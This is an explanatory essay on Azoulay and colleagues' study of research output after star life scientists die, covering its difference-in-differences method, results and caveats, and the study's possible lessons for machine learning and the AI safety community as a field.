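Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm from PubMed, an online index of biomedical papers, to decide which research belonged to a star's field. Given one article, the algorithm finds others on similar topics, using words in their titles and abstracts and keywords that professional indexers assign. It does not use citations or past collaborations, so it does not favour the star's friends.

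Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. In his last five full years, he was the last author, and so the head of the laboratory, on 12 papers. For one of them, a 1998 article on how budding yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 related articles. Herskowitz's past or present collaborators had worked on eight of those. Each of the 12 papers, together with its related articles, made up a separate subfield, and the 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total.

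The subfields in this study are very narrow, averaging about 76 articles by the year of the star's death. A "field" here is more like the genetics of spore formation in yeast than genetics as a whole.

For comparison, the researchers looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who had not died. The papers also had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be close in age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. This produced 31,142 control subfields, about ten for every subfield that lost a star. The researchers assigned each control the year in which the star in its matched subfield died.

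### How difference-in-differences works

Comparing a subfield before and after a death would be misleading on its own, because interest in a narrow topic rises and falls anyway. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a control group from the change in the group of interest, which economists call the treated group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

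Because subfields differ in size, Azoulay and colleagues compared proportional changes instead:

effect = (treated after / treated before) / (control after / control before) − 1.

Suppose that people who had never written a paper with the star published 50 papers in the star's subfield in the five years before the death and 44 in the five years after. In a control subfield, the figures for the same periods were 40 and 32. (These numbers are invented.) The effect is

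(44 / 50) / (32 / 40) − 1 = 0.88 / 0.80 − 1 = 10%.

Suppose output in a star's subfield fell by 12% after the star's death, but the control group suggests it would have fallen by 20% if the star had lived. The estimated effect would be a 10% rise relative to the control. The real data look similar. Activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, and the "surge" of outside work that the study describes is, on average, a slower decline.

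The full model estimates the effect across all the subfields at once:

expected papers per year = exp(β₀ + β₁ × After + β₂ × After × Treated + *f*(age) + δ + γ).

"After" is 1 in the years following the death (or the assigned date, for a control) and 0 before it. "Treated" is 1 for subfields that lost a star and 0 for controls. The last three terms adjust for the subfield's age, the calendar year and permanent differences between subfields. β₂ is the coefficient of interest, and e^β₂ − 1 converts it to a percentage change.

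This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if nobody had died. Nobody can check that directly, but they did follow similar paths before the deaths. The causation could also run the other way, if the stress of fighting off challengers contributed to a star's death. In the study's online appendix, Azoulay and colleagues excluded everyone who died of a heart attack, and the estimate rose slightly.

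### Who published less and who published more

After a star died, past co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the controls. Everyone else published 8.6% more, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 15%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though that rise could be due to chance. NIH grants followed the same pattern. The decline among co-authors and the increase among everyone else both grew over time.

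Almost all the rise among non-collaborators came from papers that other scientists later cited heavily. The table gives the study's estimates as percentages and ranks papers against all biomedical articles from the same year.

| Eventual citation rank | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Second quarter | +1% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | +3% (could be chance) |
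| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The new papers dealt with the subfield's central topics but drew on sources outside it. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited at least some of its work did not rise. The new papers also tended to build on more recent research. Azoulay and colleagues scored them on a version of the disruption index, a disputed measure of whether a paper replaces earlier ideas. They found growth in papers with middling scores but none in the most disruptive papers.

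Most of the subfield's growth after the star's death came from scientists who had published little or nothing in it while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's rivals within the subfield to take over instead.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Deliberate obstruction seems an unlikely explanation. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. Leaving those people out hardly changed the results.

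Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star. To test this, they split the subfields at the median on each of several measures and estimated the rise in papers by non-collaborators separately for each half. The first three rows of the table cover all the stars, and the rest cover only the more highly cited half.

| Measure | Rise where it was low | Rise where it was high |
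|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 7% | 13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | 22% | 7% |
| Share of references to work inside the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Tendency of co-authors to work in cliques | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | 14% | −8% |
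| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

Outsiders responded more to the deaths of more eminent stars, as the theory of deterrence predicts. But the same pattern could appear without any intimidation if a leading laboratory solved the best problems first and left little for anyone else until it closed. The study can't distinguish a scientist who was afraid to contradict Herskowitz from one who expected him to solve the problem first, and only the fear would be evidence that eminent people hold back new ideas.

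The other six rows describe the subfield and collaborators the star left behind. Fewer outsiders entered the subfield when it was close-knit or when the star's collaborators had more influence over funding and journals. The number of editorials the collaborators had written serves as a rough measure of their influence over journals, because full records of editorial boards were not easily available.

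The evidence about collaborators is weaker than it looks in the table. Many of the differences between the two halves could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and caution that all these comparisons show only correlations, because close-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways. Among the less-cited stars, the pattern largely disappeared. In two of the six comparisons it reversed, with more outsiders entering the subfields that should have been harder to enter.

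### Outsiders are not the same as the young

The study compares subfields that lost a star with subfields that did not, rather than young scientists with old ones. A 58-year-old immunologist who moves into cancer research after a star's death counts as an outsider. The star's 28-year-old doctoral student counts as a collaborator if the two have written a paper together, and collaborators' output fell.

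Data on true beginners are sparse, since only about 1% of the papers in these subfields came from people publishing for the first time. Their output rose by an estimated 8%, but the true figure could be anything from a fall of 8% to a rise of 27%. The researchers could also identify authors only if they had at some point held an American medical faculty post or an NIH grant, so students who later left academia do not appear.

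The best hint that rising scientists benefited is that papers by future members of the two National Academies, or future holders of a prestigious research post at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, increased by about 23%. Papers by scientists who already had these honours increased by about 8%, which could be chance. Those not yet honoured were presumably earlier in their careers, though well past being students.

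The stars' ages fit Planck's remark poorly. If people resisted new ideas more as they aged, the deaths of the oldest stars should have made the most difference. Azoulay and colleagues found instead that papers by non-collaborators rose by about 11% after the death of a star under 61 and by only 1% after the death of an older one. The gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 if the two estimates are independent), and the older stars may already have lost much of their influence. Even so, the result weakens the case for using the study against elderly sceptics.

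The stars were not generally behind the times. Outsiders published more after the deaths of stars whose recent work used newer ideas than other work in the subfield. If those stars discouraged newcomers, they did so while they were still leading the subfield.

A change in retirement rules would test more directly whether older scientists hold fields back, because retirement removes people by age. Larrègue and Gingras point out that France, Germany and Switzerland still require professors to retire but do not score higher for disruption than the United States, which no longer requires it. This is weak evidence because national scores can vary for reasons unrelated to innovation.

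### How firm the findings are

A death works best as a natural experiment when it is sudden, because a star who knows that death is approaching can groom successors or wind down projects. About half of the 452 stars died after a long illness, and about 41% died suddenly. After sudden deaths, papers by non-collaborators rose by only 3% overall, which could be chance, compared with 14% after foreseeable deaths. For papers in the top 5% by citations, the rises were large and similar in both groups. The evidence for a rise in outsiders' important papers is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rise in their total output.

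The size of the rise, 8.6% in the main result, also depends on choices in the analysis. With one control for each treated subfield instead of about ten, the rise shrinks to 5% and is no longer statistically significant. When Azoulay and colleagues combined each star's subfields into one, it grew to 28%. All three estimates are increases.

More work in one subfield can mean less in another. Azoulay and colleagues followed scientists who had worked on the star's topics without collaborating with the star, and found no sustained increase in their total output after the death. Their new papers in the subfield apparently replaced, at least partly, work they would have done elsewhere. However, this check excluded scientists who first entered the subfield after the death, and they account for most of the effect. The study shows that research changed direction, but not whether science as a whole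 advanced faster.

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, re-examined a secondary calculation in the study. Almost a third of the yearly counts of papers were zero, and zero has no logarithm, so Azoulay and colleagues had checked their results with a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works at zero. Chen and Roth proved that estimates from such functions can depend on the outcome's units. Multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, should not change a percentage effect, but it raised one of the 2019 study's estimates from 0.003 to 0.017, the largest proportional change among the ten papers they re-ran. This does not affect the main results, which come from Poisson regression, a method for counts that Chen and Roth recommend.

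Azoulay and colleagues became more cautious about what their results meant. They opened the summary of a July 2015 draft by answering the title's question with "Sort of." In a later working paper, they concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". They left that judgement out of the final summary and wrote in the conclusion that the implications for social welfare were ambiguous. For example, gatekeeping might help a field in its early days by letting researchers build on shared assumptions and methods. The hope of shaping a field might also encourage scientists to take risks.

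Some later papers have described the study less carefully. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) says it empirically confirms Planck's claim, though it also notes that methods relying on special events such as deaths can't be scaled up. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) states that outsiders did not come in when the star's former collaborators kept control of journals or funding, but the study's estimates for such subfields were mostly smaller, not zero, and the differences were uncertain. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reused the same subfields to study how ideas spread and decline, but took the original finding as given without retesting it.

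### Machine learning researchers as the incumbents

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly independent groups. Any application to AI is an analogy, and what it suggests depends on who the incumbents in AI are.

If the leading scientists in this analogy are established machine learning researchers and the outsiders are the AI safety community, the analogy favours the community. Some academics with good arguments may have kept quiet rather than contradict famous colleagues. In that case, few senior academics voiced concern partly because others were deterred, and critics can't treat all of that silence as expert rejection.

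But most of the newcomers in the biomedical study were working scientists with a record in another subfield, and they took on questions that specialists already cared about. Much of the AI safety community instead asked a question that most specialists were not asking. Carol, the electrical engineer in the earlier example, resembles the study's newcomers much more than Dev does, since he has worked only inside the community.

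A field's leading scientists can also help a new idea spread during their lifetimes. Concern about AI risk has spread partly through Hinton and Bengio, who were already among the most eminent people in machine learning when they began to warn about it.

Another difference is that training the most advanced AI models requires expensive, specialised equipment. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to succeed a star who dies where research needs such equipment, because outsiders depend on whoever controls it. The nearest biomedical equivalent is large clinical trials. In subfields that relied on them, the estimated rise was about 9%, much like elsewhere. However, these were only a tenth of the subfields, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the need for expensive equipment makes a difference.

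Much AI research also takes place in companies, and the study doesn't show whether its results apply to industry. A company that could profit from an outsider's method has a reason to adopt it, even if a famous professor dismisses it. The company has less reason to welcome an outsider who says its product is dangerous. AI researchers might therefore be more open than biologists to new techniques but less open to warnings.

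### The AI safety community as the incumbent

The analogy is very different if the incumbents are the AI safety community's own leading figures and the people around them. Several of the study's measures of a closed subfield have counterparts in the community's small circle of donors and its reliance on referrals. If the tentative biomedical findings carried over, newcomers with different ideas would be slow to arrive even after a founder left.

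The community's youth would not prevent this, because a group can recruit hundreds of young people a year and still hear few ideas from elsewhere if its senior members train them all in the same way. In the study's terms, a 27-year-old MATS fellow who writes a first paper with a prominent alignment researcher would be a collaborator. An outsider would be someone like a public health specialist who had spent 20 years in government.

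*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes how researchers in a closed field may believe that they keep confirming a result because it is true, when their studies agree because they share techniques, assumptions, data and even people. Ten forecasters who each extrapolate the same chart of AI progress will probably reach similar dates for AGI, but their agreement adds little to the evidence in the chart. The same applies to ten sceptics who learned from one professor that neural networks can't reason.

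The AI safety community may not be closed in the way the study describes. The biomedical subfields were past their peak, while AI safety research is growing fast and some of its training organisations recruit outside the usual circles. The field is also young enough that shared assumptions might still do more good than harm, a possibility Azoulay and colleagues allow. But growth alone does not bring in outside ideas, because most newcomers learn the subject from people already in the field.

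Both applications can be right, because, as *The Social Abduction of Science* puts it, "every insider from one field is an outsider to others." A senior alignment researcher may struggle to get a hearing at a machine learning conference and also turn down a grant proposal from an unfamiliar economist.

Researchers could easily measure some of this by counting how often AI safety papers cite work from outside the community. They could also calculate the study's measure of cliques, which is how often two people who share a co-author have also written with each other. A high score would directly support the charge of insularity, without requiring data on anyone's age.

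It would be harder to show that leading figures in AI safety keep outsiders away. A study could count newcomers to topics before and after a prominent researcher left, and compare them with similar topics whose leading researcher stayed. But researchers often change topics because the old one has stopped producing results, and newcomers might stay away for the same reason. Deaths suit this method better because people seldom choose when they die.
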